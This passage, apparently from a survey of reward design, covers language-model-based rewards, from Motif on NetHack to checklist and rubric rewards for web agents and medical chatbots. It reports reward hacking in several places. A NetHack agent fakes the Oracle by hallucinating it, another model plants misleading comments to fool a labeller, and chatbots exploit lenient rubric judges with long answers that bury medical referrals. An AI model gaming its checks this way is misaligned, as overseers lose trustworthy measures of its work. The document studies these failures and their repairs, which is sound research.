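1. The researchers recorded agents that were learning to raise the game's score, and drew 500,000 pairs of observations from the recordings. The language model Llama 2 compared the messages in each pair and chose one or neither. Its prompt told it to prefer agents that maximise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down stairs.
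2. They trained a small network, the reward model, to give each message m a score r(m) that fits these choices.
3. An agent learned to play by reinforcement learning, with rewards from the reward model, from the task, or from both.

In the second stage, the probability that message 1 beats message 2 is

P(m₁ ≻ m₂) = exp(r(m₁)) / [exp(r(m₁)) + exp(r(m₂))]

so a message that scores one point more than another should win about 73 per cent of comparisons. In the third stage, the shaping reward for a message is

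r(m) / N(m)³

if r(m) is at least the median score, and 0 otherwise. N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared in the current attempt. A message earns an eighth of its original reward the second time and a twenty-seventh the third time. However often the agent triggers it, the total never exceeds about 1.2 times the first payment. EAGER removes answered questions for the same reason. When Klissarov and colleagues left out the division by N(m)³, agents got stuck in endless loops, trying to pick up and use objects for which they had no suitable action.

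Llama 2's preferences were not always well founded. It preferred "There is a staircase up here" to "It's solid stone" because a staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon, although this one led up. Even so, agents trained only on the resulting reward got a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself. They also played more like people. Each player starts with a pet, and killing it raises the score. Agents trained on the score killed the pet in 99.4 per cent of games, compared with 33.4 per cent for agents trained on Motif's reward, though the second figure varied widely between runs.

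### Hallucinating the Oracle

The hardest task was to find the Oracle, a character who lives somewhere between the fifth and ninth levels. The task reward was 50 for success and 0 otherwise. The program counted the task as done when the symbol for the Oracle appeared in a square next to the agent.

The table combines the paper's results with those from *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, a post by D'Oro, one of the paper's two lead authors.

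| Reward during training | Success rate | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0 | learned nothing useful |
| Motif's reward only | 0 | explored, fought and played cautiously |
| Both | about 30% | almost never left the first level |

Three standard curiosity methods also made no meaningful progress, so 30 per cent looked like a breakthrough. Klissarov and colleagues then watched what the successful agents were doing:

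1. The agent stays on the first level, surviving for thousands of turns, until it meets a yellow mold, one of the game's hundreds of kinds of monster.
2. It kills the mold and immediately eats the corpse, which is a hallucinogen.
3. While the agent hallucinates, the game draws every monster as some other, randomly chosen character.
4. The agent finds another monster and stands next to it without attacking.
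5. The monster's appearance keeps changing. When the game happens to draw it as the Oracle, the program declares the task complete.

A reader who knew NetHack well pointed out in the comments on D'Oro's post that, with about 385 kinds of monster, the agent would have to stand beside a monster for about 137 turns to have a 30 per cent chance of seeing the Oracle, far longer than a beginner's character is likely to survive. One of the lead authors looked again and found that the agent had avoided this danger by pressing Enter, which makes the game redraw the hallucinated monsters without letting any time pass. The agent could press it until the Oracle appeared, without giving the monster a turn to attack.

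Unlike in the case of the bicycle that rode in circles, the shaping reward did not outweigh the task reward. The published code and settings multiply the task reward by 10 and Motif's reward by 0.1, so finding the Oracle was worth 500 points, while a message that scored one standard deviation above average was worth 0.1. The agent was pursuing the task reward, which was itself flawed.

### Misalignment by composition

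Klissarov and colleagues call the general problem misalignment by composition. An agent trained on either of two rewards alone behaves acceptably, but an agent trained on their sum behaves in a way nobody wanted. They suggest the same could happen to chatbots, which developers often train on several rewards at once.

The task reward was worse than the name suggests, because it would always have rewarded an agent for reaching a hallucinated Oracle. As D'Oro's post makes clear, agents trained on it alone behaved acceptably only because they were too incompetent to exploit this flaw. Motif's reward taught the agent to survive, explore and fight, and these skills let it do so.

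It may also have taught more specific skills. Among the messages that the reward model scored highest, several report kills and two offer the agent a corpse to eat. The agent starts the hallucination by killing a monster and eating it. Klissarov and colleagues did not test whether these rewards mattered, but they trained another agent that got the same reward for every message. That agent made no meaningful progress on the Oracle task, so the language model's preferences helped make the trick possible.

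Another reader asked whether the language model had suggested the trick or the agent had found it on its own. A commenter who had spoken to the author answered that the agent found it through reinforcement learning, and that the language model only supplied a shaping reward that made the agent more capable. The method supports this answer, because Llama 2 compared only two messages at a time, finished before the agent began to learn, and had a prompt that did not mention the Oracle.

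But whether the agent cheated depended on the wording of that prompt. The researchers wrote a second version with almost the same meaning, in which they called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked for a comment on uncertainty, and asked which message was most likely to show improvement towards the goal. Agents trained with this version went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. The two prompts gave about the same results on the task of maximising the game's score.

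The change of wording altered Llama 2's preferences, which altered the reward model and then the agent's behaviour. Since the researchers compared only two prompts on this task, we don't know which of the changes mattered, or how often a given wording leads to cheating. A designer could not have predicted the difference by reading the prompts. The second prompt also didn't fix the task reward, which would still have rewarded the agent for hallucinating if it had learned to do so.

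### What a guarantee would have protected

Motif does not guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same, but such a guarantee would not necessarily have prevented the cheating. A designer could have added one by, for example, subtracting all the bonuses at the end of each attempt. Suppose a skilled agent could reach the real Oracle in 10 per cent of attempts (an invented figure) and hallucinate it in 30 per cent. Ignoring discounting, the agent would earn an average task reward of 5 points per attempt by looking for the Oracle and 15 by hallucinating it. The cheating policy would still rank higher, because the shaping reward would not change the ranking of policies.

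The guarantee also concerns only which policies are best, not which ones an agent learns. Before Motif, hallucinating the Oracle already earned the full task reward, but no agent in these experiments was good enough to do it. A shaping reward can therefore meet every condition of the theorem and still lead an agent to exploit a flaw that was previously harmless.

This also applies to rewards based on questions. BabyAI's check for success is reliable, so an agent that gets better at earning the task reward gets better at the task. If the check were as easy to fool as NetHack's, EAGER's bonuses could help an agent become skilled enough to fool it. EAGER would then subtract the bonuses as designed, but the agent would keep the full task reward for a false success.

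The questions might not expose the trick either. "Find the Oracle" would give one question, "find the ___", and an answerer that looked for the Oracle's symbol would fill the gap correctly even when the agent had hallucinated the symbol. None of the questions would be about hallucination, because the instruction does not mention it, although a model that read the whole screen could detect it from the bottom line, which shows when the agent is hallucinating.

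### The repair and later work

Klissarov and colleagues repaired the task reward by counting a success only if the agent was not hallucinating. Agents given both rewards still solved this version, though less often than the original. Motif's reward had enabled real progress as well as cheating, but because the check was flawed, the original success rate overstated that progress. The repair was simple once the researchers had seen the trick, but they could not have discovered it from the success rate alone.

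Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), two of whom had worked on Motif, kept the original task for completeness in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, although the repaired version was available and they knew that agents could cheat on the original. Their system has the language model label messages while the agent is learning, so it needs no recordings of earlier agents. In its most successful version, the language model marks single messages as helpful or unhelpful, and a classifier learns to do the same.

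Over five runs, this version matched Motif on every task except the Oracle, where it did worse than Motif but far better than the task reward alone. These figures count a hallucinated Oracle as a success, so they cannot show which system was better at finding the real one.

Zheng and colleagues also reran Motif with a newer language model, Llama 3.1, and found no significant difference on the Oracle task between its 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions. In the original experiments, agents had found the Oracle much more consistently with the largest Llama 2 than with the two smaller ones. With the default prompt, that higher success rate may mean that the largest model led agents to cheat more reliably rather than play better.

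*On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2024) also reuses the default prompt, nearly unchanged, to build NetHack rewards.

Dharna and colleagues' 2026 account of the case gives the success rate as 40 per cent, while the original paper reports about 30. They add that earlier algorithms had not found the trick, and that Motif's researchers attributed its discovery to a more powerful search, which exposed the agent to rarer parts of the game. A task reward that no agent has exploited so far may therefore still be exploitable by a stronger one.

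### Other agents that changed the evidence

D'Oro's post calls the behaviour wireheading, which means interfering with the signal a reward depends on. The program needed evidence that the agent could not alter, such as the game's internal record of which monster stood in the square. A more accurate reading of the screen would not have helped, because the Oracle's symbol really was displayed there.

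Dharna and colleagues describe several related cases, including a 2017 experiment in which people watched a simulated robot hand through a single camera and judged whether it was grasping an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The experimenters added visual cues that made depth easier to judge. Unlike the NetHack agent, which altered its screen, the robot controlled what the camera could see.

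In another case, one language model wrote programming puzzles and a second labelled them by the skills they required. The first began adding comments that listed skills the code did not need, and the second copied those skills into its labels. This made the collection look far more varied than it was.

The closest parallel is an agent that OpenAI trained to play Minecraft, a game in which players make tools from materials they gather. If a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory without being made. The reward program counted such items as obtained, so the agent learned to get them this way. It then could not make a pickaxe, because that requires a real crafting table.

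The trick did not appear when the researchers started from a version of the agent trained on the first few minutes of human games. They suggest that this version already knew how to make the basic items properly. Greater skill prevented cheating in Minecraft, whereas in NetHack it made cheating possible. This is probably because a fake crafting table earns one reward but blocks all the later ones that depend on a real table, while a hallucinated Oracle ended the attempt with the full reward. If the agent had also needed to consult the Oracle, a monster that merely looked like her would not have been enough.

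## Checklists and rubrics written from a request

EAGER makes questions only by masking words in the instruction, so "open the green door" gives no question about the key. A language model can also write questions about things that a request implies but does not name. Since 2025, researchers have used this approach to build rewards for web agents, tool-using agents and chatbots. One model turns the request into a checklist or rubric, a list of separate criteria. A second model, the judge, decides whether the behaviour or answer meets each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts into a score. As in EAGER, the questions come from the goal, but most answers are "yes" or "no" instead of a hidden word.

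### Choosing a web agent's next click

*Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge built to score every action a web-browsing agent takes, not just the finished attempt, because mistakes on the web can be permanent. For example, an agent that tries eight times to book a flight so that a program can keep the best attempt may end up with eight non-refundable tickets.

Before the agent starts, Web-Shepherd writes a checklist of milestones, usually three to five. The items are deliberately broad. Setting two separate filters counts as one item, "filtering", so that the list suits different websites and different orders of work. When the agent proposes an action, the judge reads the request, the checklist, the page and the action. It writes a short comment and then answers "Yes", "No" or "In Progress" for each item. The score uses the probabilities of these answers:

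r(o, a) = (1/L) Σ [P(Yes) + 0.5 · P(In Progress)]

where o is the page, a the proposed action and L the number of items in the sum.

Suppose the request is "Find a wireless mouse for under $30 and add it to the cart." The checklist has three items: find wireless mice, limit the price to $30, and add a mouse to the cart. The agent has already searched for wireless mice, and the first result costs $45. The table compares three possible next actions. Each cell gives invented probabilities for "Yes" and "In Progress".

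| Proposed action | Find mice | Limit the price | Add to cart | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter 30 as the maximum price | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.30, 0.60 | 0, 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Open the page for the $45 mouse | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.10 | 0, 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Add the $45 mouse to the cart | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.05, 0 | 0.90, 0.05 | 0.65 |

Setting the price limit rightly scores higher than opening the wrong page. But adding the wrong mouse scores highest, because completing the last item adds more to the score than ignoring the price takes away. Rewording that item as "add a mouse that costs under $30" would prevent this.

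To train the judge, Kim and colleagues had people write requests for 50 websites and record how to carry them out. GPT-4o wrote the checklists, and other models supplied wrong actions for comparison. The researchers then tested whether the judge ranked an expert's action above four wrong ones at every step of a task. The version with 8 billion parameters did so for 85 per cent of the tasks from WebArena, a set of imitation websites, compared with 15 per cent for GPT-4o using the same checklists.

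In a second test, an agent proposed five actions at each step and carried out the one with the highest score. The table gives success rates on 165 WebArena tasks.

| Judge | GPT-4o-mini as agent | GPT-4o as agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini with a checklist | 24.2% | 26.7% |
| Web-Shepherd (8 billion parameters) | 34.5% | 39.4% |

Without a checklist, GPT-4o-mini was a much worse judge, and its judgements lowered its own success rate as an agent to 15.8 per cent. A checklist helps a weak judge, but using the trained judge helped far more.

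These experiments used the score only to choose among five actions. Kim and colleagues left reinforcement learning for later because of its cost, so this work does not show how an agent would behave after long training on the score. If the agent received the score as a reward at every step, it could complete two of the three checklist items, stop, and collect two thirds of the maximum reward until time ran out. Rewarding only changes in the score would avoid this, as potential-based shaping does. Some checklists also caused errors by including steps that the website did not allow, such as using a filter it did not have.

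### Training a tool-using agent

In *CM2*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) used checklists to train agents that talk with a user over several turns and call tools such as search engines and databases. GPT-5 writes each checklist from a recorded conversation rather than from the request alone. It infers what the user wanted at each turn and writes yes-or-no questions about it. Each question comes with a pointer to the evidence in the recording, a condition for passing, a weight, and a list of any items the agent must complete first.

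In one recording, the payment for a van exceeds the user's $500 target. The agent satisfies the checklist item if it suggests cheaper options instead of going on to write a caption. The item is worth a fifth of that turn's reward and only counts once the agent has completed an earlier item.

The reward for a whole conversation is

R = (1/L) Σₜ Σ_c w(t, c) · r(t, c)

where L is the number of turns and w(t, c) the weight of item c in turn t. The weights in each turn add up to 1. The term r(t, c) is 1 if the judge's verdict on the item changes from "no" to "yes" after all its prerequisites are complete, and 0 otherwise. This restores the order of events, which EAGER's questions lose. With such a checklist, an agent that opened the grey door before moving the blue key would get no credit for the door. Like EAGER, however, the formula takes nothing back if the agent later undoes what it has done.

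Building thousands of working tools would have been expensive, so a language model imitated more than 5,000 of them. If the agent made exactly the same call as in the recording, the program returned the recorded result. The judge was a small model that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. The table compares CM2 with a model trained to imitate the same conversations, and with the judge acting as an agent.

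| Benchmark | Imitation | CM2 | The judge as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 18.4 | 26.8 | 32.0 |
| BFCL-V4, several turns | 26.8 | 36.5 | 34.3 |
| BFCL-V4, web search | 13.5 | 27.5 | 20.5 |
| ToolSandbox | 55.3 | 68.2 | 65.2 |

These benchmarks have their own scoring, so the agent had learned more than how to get high scores from its judge. It also outperformed the judge on three of the four, which makes sense if checking one narrow question is easier than holding the conversation.

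Zhang and colleagues also tried rewarding the agent at the step where it completed each checklist item, as EAGER does. The agent learned faster at first, but its training collapsed earlier and more severely than with a single reward for the whole conversation. They suspect that the judge's random errors do more damage when each one affects a single step than when they average out in a total over many items. The checklist reward itself collapsed, so this was a failure to learn, not over-optimisation.

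A checklist written from a single recording is also biased toward what the recorded assistant did, so an agent that helps the user in a different but equally good way may fail some items. The program ends the conversation early if the agent misses a required item, because the user's next message is fixed in advance.

### Judges that give credit too easily

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the method in *Rubrics as Rewards* to train chatbots on open questions in medicine and science. A model writes 7 to 20 weighted criteria for each question. The reward is either the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets or an overall grade from a judge that has read the criteria. On HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, training on the overall grade led to scores up to 31 per cent higher, in relative terms, than training on a judge's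 grade without criteria.

In 2026 several groups studied what happens when such training runs longer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot once with a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models, which had no influence on training, graded the same answers on the same criteria, so any difference between the panel's grades and the training judge's came from the judges and not the rubric.

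Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the chatbot had just begun to earn credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Verdicts that wrongly gave credit, before training | New credits that the panel rejected, during training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 10.3% | 39% → 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 19.8% | 63% → 75% |
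| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, most of what the chatbot appeared to be learning was wrong, according to the panel. The 10 per cent error rate before training did little to predict this. On HealthBench, the medical chatbot trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end. Chatbots with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited GPT-4o-mini about as much as the small one did.

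The researchers sorted 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit by cause. In 36 per cent, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35 per cent, it filled in something the answer had left unsaid. In the remaining 29 per cent, it accepted a related idea, or just the right general topic, in place of a specific claim. These proportions hardly changed during training. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes, though only about a seventh as many. The chatbot apparently gave more of the answers that judges were already prone to misread, rather than finding new ways to mislead them.

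A designer cannot always afford a panel of large models, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the chatbot's own probabilities. They had it write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the chatbot learns the rubric's requirements. With the cheap judge, the gap stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end. A designer could use this sign to decide when to stop, but it doesn't make further training more useful. The researchers trained each version only once, so the exact timing may vary.

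### Hiding criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, also trained chatbots with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about twenty times as much, grade the chatbots' answers to questions from sources not used in training.

For the largest medical chatbot, both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 per cent. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall with learned reward models. A training judge that was too generous by a constant amount could not produce this pattern. Late in training, the answers were full of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

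Yang and colleagues suspected that the fixed rubric encouraged such shortcuts. If a tidy list always earns the point for good organisation, training reinforces it at every step. They therefore hid a random share of the criteria at each step. They scored all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, because training compares those answers with one another.

Hiding a share f of the criteria shrinks an answer's average lead over its competitors to 1 − f of its original size, whatever the source of the lead. It also makes the lead vary from step to step, with a variance of

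f(1 − f) Σ wₖ²δₖ²

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and δₖ is how far the answer's verdict on it, 1 or 0, exceeds the average verdict of the group. Suppose that two answers each lead by 4 points, one through a single criterion worth 4 and the other through four criteria worth 1 each, and that the program hides half the criteria. Both now lead by 2 points on average. But taking δ as 1 for these criteria, the standard deviation is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. The lead that depends on one criterion is thus a less reliable guide for training. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and not as a proven explanation.

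The next table gives the stronger judge's scores for chatbots with 8 billion parameters. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria hidden | Medicine: peak | Medicine: late | Science: peak | Science: late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Hiding criteria helped mostly after the score had peaked, so someone who stopped training at the peak would gain little from it. In science, the score still fell by 16.4 points with half the criteria hidden, compared with 21.5 points with none hidden. In medicine, hiding 60 per cent of the criteria was slightly worse than hiding none, probably because too few remained to cover every aspect of a good answer.

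Rubrics often contain repeated criteria, which weakens the method. If three criteria state the same requirement and the program hides each with a probability of one half, all three are hidden only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also hid similar criteria together. This raised the stronger judge's scores in both subjects and at all three model sizes. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers lowered the late medical score to 27.0, below the result with no intervention. The researchers suggest that this weighting concentrates training on the criteria the chatbot is already learning to exploit.

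### What the criteria leave out

Even a perfect judge would only check what is in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with the medical chatbot trained on the stronger judge. The panel of three models preferred the trained chatbot's answers to the untrained chatbot's on 85.8 per cent of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained chatbot's on 78.4 per cent when it didn't.

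On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. This was probably because about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 per cent depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list what a good answer should include than every way it could go wrong. Image captioners also became more verbose under a similar reward.

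Another gap appears among good answers. If two answers meet every criterion, the rubric cannot tell the excellent one from the merely adequate one. The analysis in *Chasing the Tail* by Zhang, Wang and colleagues shows why this matters so much. In their model, training multiplies the probability of an answer with proxy reward r by a factor proportional to

e^(r/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the original model. Suppose the original answers are spread evenly over rewards from 0 to 1, and β is 0.1. After training, about 63 per cent of the answers come from what was the top tenth by reward, and less than 1 per cent from the bottom half. The order in which the proxy ranks poor answers then hardly matters, because the trained model almost never gives them.

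To sharpen the rubrics at the top, these researchers had GPT-4.1 compare the two highest-scoring answers to a question and write a criterion that separated them. One such criterion required a medical answer to mention urgent imaging. After several rounds with varied answers, the rubrics picked the better of two strong answers 47.9 per cent of the time, up from 40.3 per cent. (Ties counted as mistakes, so these figures are not necessarily worse than guessing.)

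Medical chatbots trained on the refined rubrics beat a reference model in 34.4 per cent of comparisons, compared with 21.7 per cent for those trained on the original rubrics. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons, so part of this gain may reflect its biases, although the HealthBench score also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351. Over-optimisation still occurred with the refined rubrics, but it began later.

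### Buying back a missed decision

The rubric rewards in these four chatbot studies were all weighted sums, except the overall grade that Gunjal and colleagues tried. With a weighted sum, an answer that misses the most important point can make up the lost reward by meeting several easier criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures how much this harms medical advice.

Training a chatbot with 4 billion parameters on a weighted sum raised its coverage from 26.6 to 32.1. Coverage is its score on HealthBench's criteria for each individual case, the kind of score it was trained to raise. Its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness is its score on separate criteria, agreed on by physicians, for whether an answer gets the decision right for the particular person.

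In one test case, the user wrote only, "My baby has a fever." The trained chatbot replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires it not to bury the referral to a doctor in a long text. This is also a reason for caution about the HealthBench gains in the two earlier 2025 studies, because a HealthBench score can rise while the central decision gets worse.

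An invented example shows how the sum goes wrong. A parent reports that a six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5 °C. The first group of criteria concerns the decision, and the second concerns care in the meantime.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says a doctor must see the baby now | 2 | yes | no |
| Explains that fever at this age can be serious | 1 | yes | yes |
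| Says to keep feeding the baby | 1 | no | yes |
| Explains how to take the temperature | 1 | no | yes |
| Lists signs of dehydration | 1 | no | yes |
| Says not to overdress the baby | 1 | no | no |

The short answer earns 3 of 7 points (0.43), and the long one earns 4 of 7 (0.57). The long answer therefore scores higher even though it never says to take the baby to a doctor, a criterion with double weight.

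The proposed repair, ProRubric, counts a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If qᵢ is 1 when the answer meets criterion i and 0 when it does not, the reward is

R = Σₖ Wₖ · (Π qᵢ) / Σₖ Wₖ

where Wₖ is the total weight of group k and the product covers the criteria in that group. The short answer still scores 3/7, because it completes the first group. The long answer completes neither and scores 0.

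Grouping also changes which improvements raise the reward most. Suppose a group has four criteria of equal weight, and the chatbot meets each of the first three independently with probability 0.5. Improving on the fourth then raises the expected reward only half as much as it would if the criteria were simply added up. If those probabilities are 0.9, it raises the expected reward nearly three times as much. The chatbot therefore gains more from finishing an almost complete group than from meeting easy criteria in many groups.

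ProRubric adds to each group a failure clause, which is a condition that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. A language model forms the groups and rewrites each as a short description before training starts. To see what the different rewards encourage, the researchers edited 300 of the untrained chatbot's answers and measured how the reward changed, in points out of 100.

| Edit | Sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
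|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Remove the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Naming one more item raised the summed reward about eight times as much as removing the key advice lowered it. This check needs no training, so a designer could run it on any rubric in advance. None of the rewards fell much when the key advice was removed, perhaps because many of the original answers had already failed the relevant criteria.

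The researchers then trained chatbots on each version, with three runs per reward.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall grade from the same criteria | 36.7 | 34.9 |
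| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Lowering the length limit made answers 42 per cent shorter but did not solve the problem. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and removing the weight of duplicates didn't help either. Grouping the unchanged criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which is good evidence that adding up the scores caused part of the damage. But an overall grade from a judge that had read the same criteria worked as well as ProRubric, and so did a version that gave partial credit within groups, so the strict all-or-nothing rule is not essential. None of these versions rewards any criterion separately.

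The repair worked less well in science. Keeping the criteria's wording and changing only how the judge combined them recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. Science criteria often require a derivation, and the researchers suggest that a long list of such criteria overloads the judge unless a model rewrites them first.

### What the repairs leave open

A stronger judge corrects the answers to the questions. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, it also reduced the loss of overall quality in medicine from 2.26 points to 0.95. But it cannot penalise a fault that no criterion mentions, and using one throughout training costs much more. Hiding criteria at random costs little and works with the weak judge, but it only makes shortcuts earn reward less regularly. The judge still makes the same mistakes, and the reward is still a sum of the remaining criteria.

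Refining a rubric's criteria on strong answers helps it separate excellent answers from good ones. *Chasing the Tail* refines criteria this way but still combines them in a weighted sum, leaving other ways of combining them to future work. Its method also relies on a model identifying the difference that matters between two answers.

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the fall in quality to missing criteria, whereas *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of it to summing the criteria. An experiment in that paper's appendix suggests that both are right. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, which required the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. With the plain sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping the old criteria did. With ProRubric, it raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1. Coverage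 did not fall in either case. The new criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria measure, so these gains overstate the benefit. Still, changing the criteria and changing how they are combined each helped when the other change was already in place.

Even with grouping, the scores of different groups are still added together. If the long answer about the baby had also mentioned clothing, it would have completed the second group and scored 4/7, again beating the answer that sends the baby to a doctor. ProRubric's chatbot still wrote 9,800 characters on average, compared with 3,000 before training. Putting everything into a single group would prevent answers from adding up points this way, but in the experiments about two thirds of the sets of answers then received identical rewards, which left no differences for training to learn from.

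The other problem is that ProRubric has the judge give one verdict on a whole group of criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the most common judging mistake was accepting an answer that meets only part of a requirement. Grouping turns many simple questions into compound ones, so it may need a better judge than summing separate verdicts does. A program could instead collect a verdict on each criterion and combine the verdicts within each group, but the experiments with grouped criteria did not test this.

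None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained chatbot's 54.1. Training the chatbot to imitate existing answers, each the best of six by rubric score, raised its appropriateness to 66.3 and gave about the same HealthBench score as ProRubric. Those answers may have come from a stronger model, which could explain some of the gain. Imitation also lowered the chatbot's score on medical exam questions by 5.7 points, while ProRubric hardly lowered it. But picking the best of six answers optimises against a rubric far less than hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning do, and the same kind of criteria that gave poor results under heavy optimisation were good enough for choosing answers to imitate.
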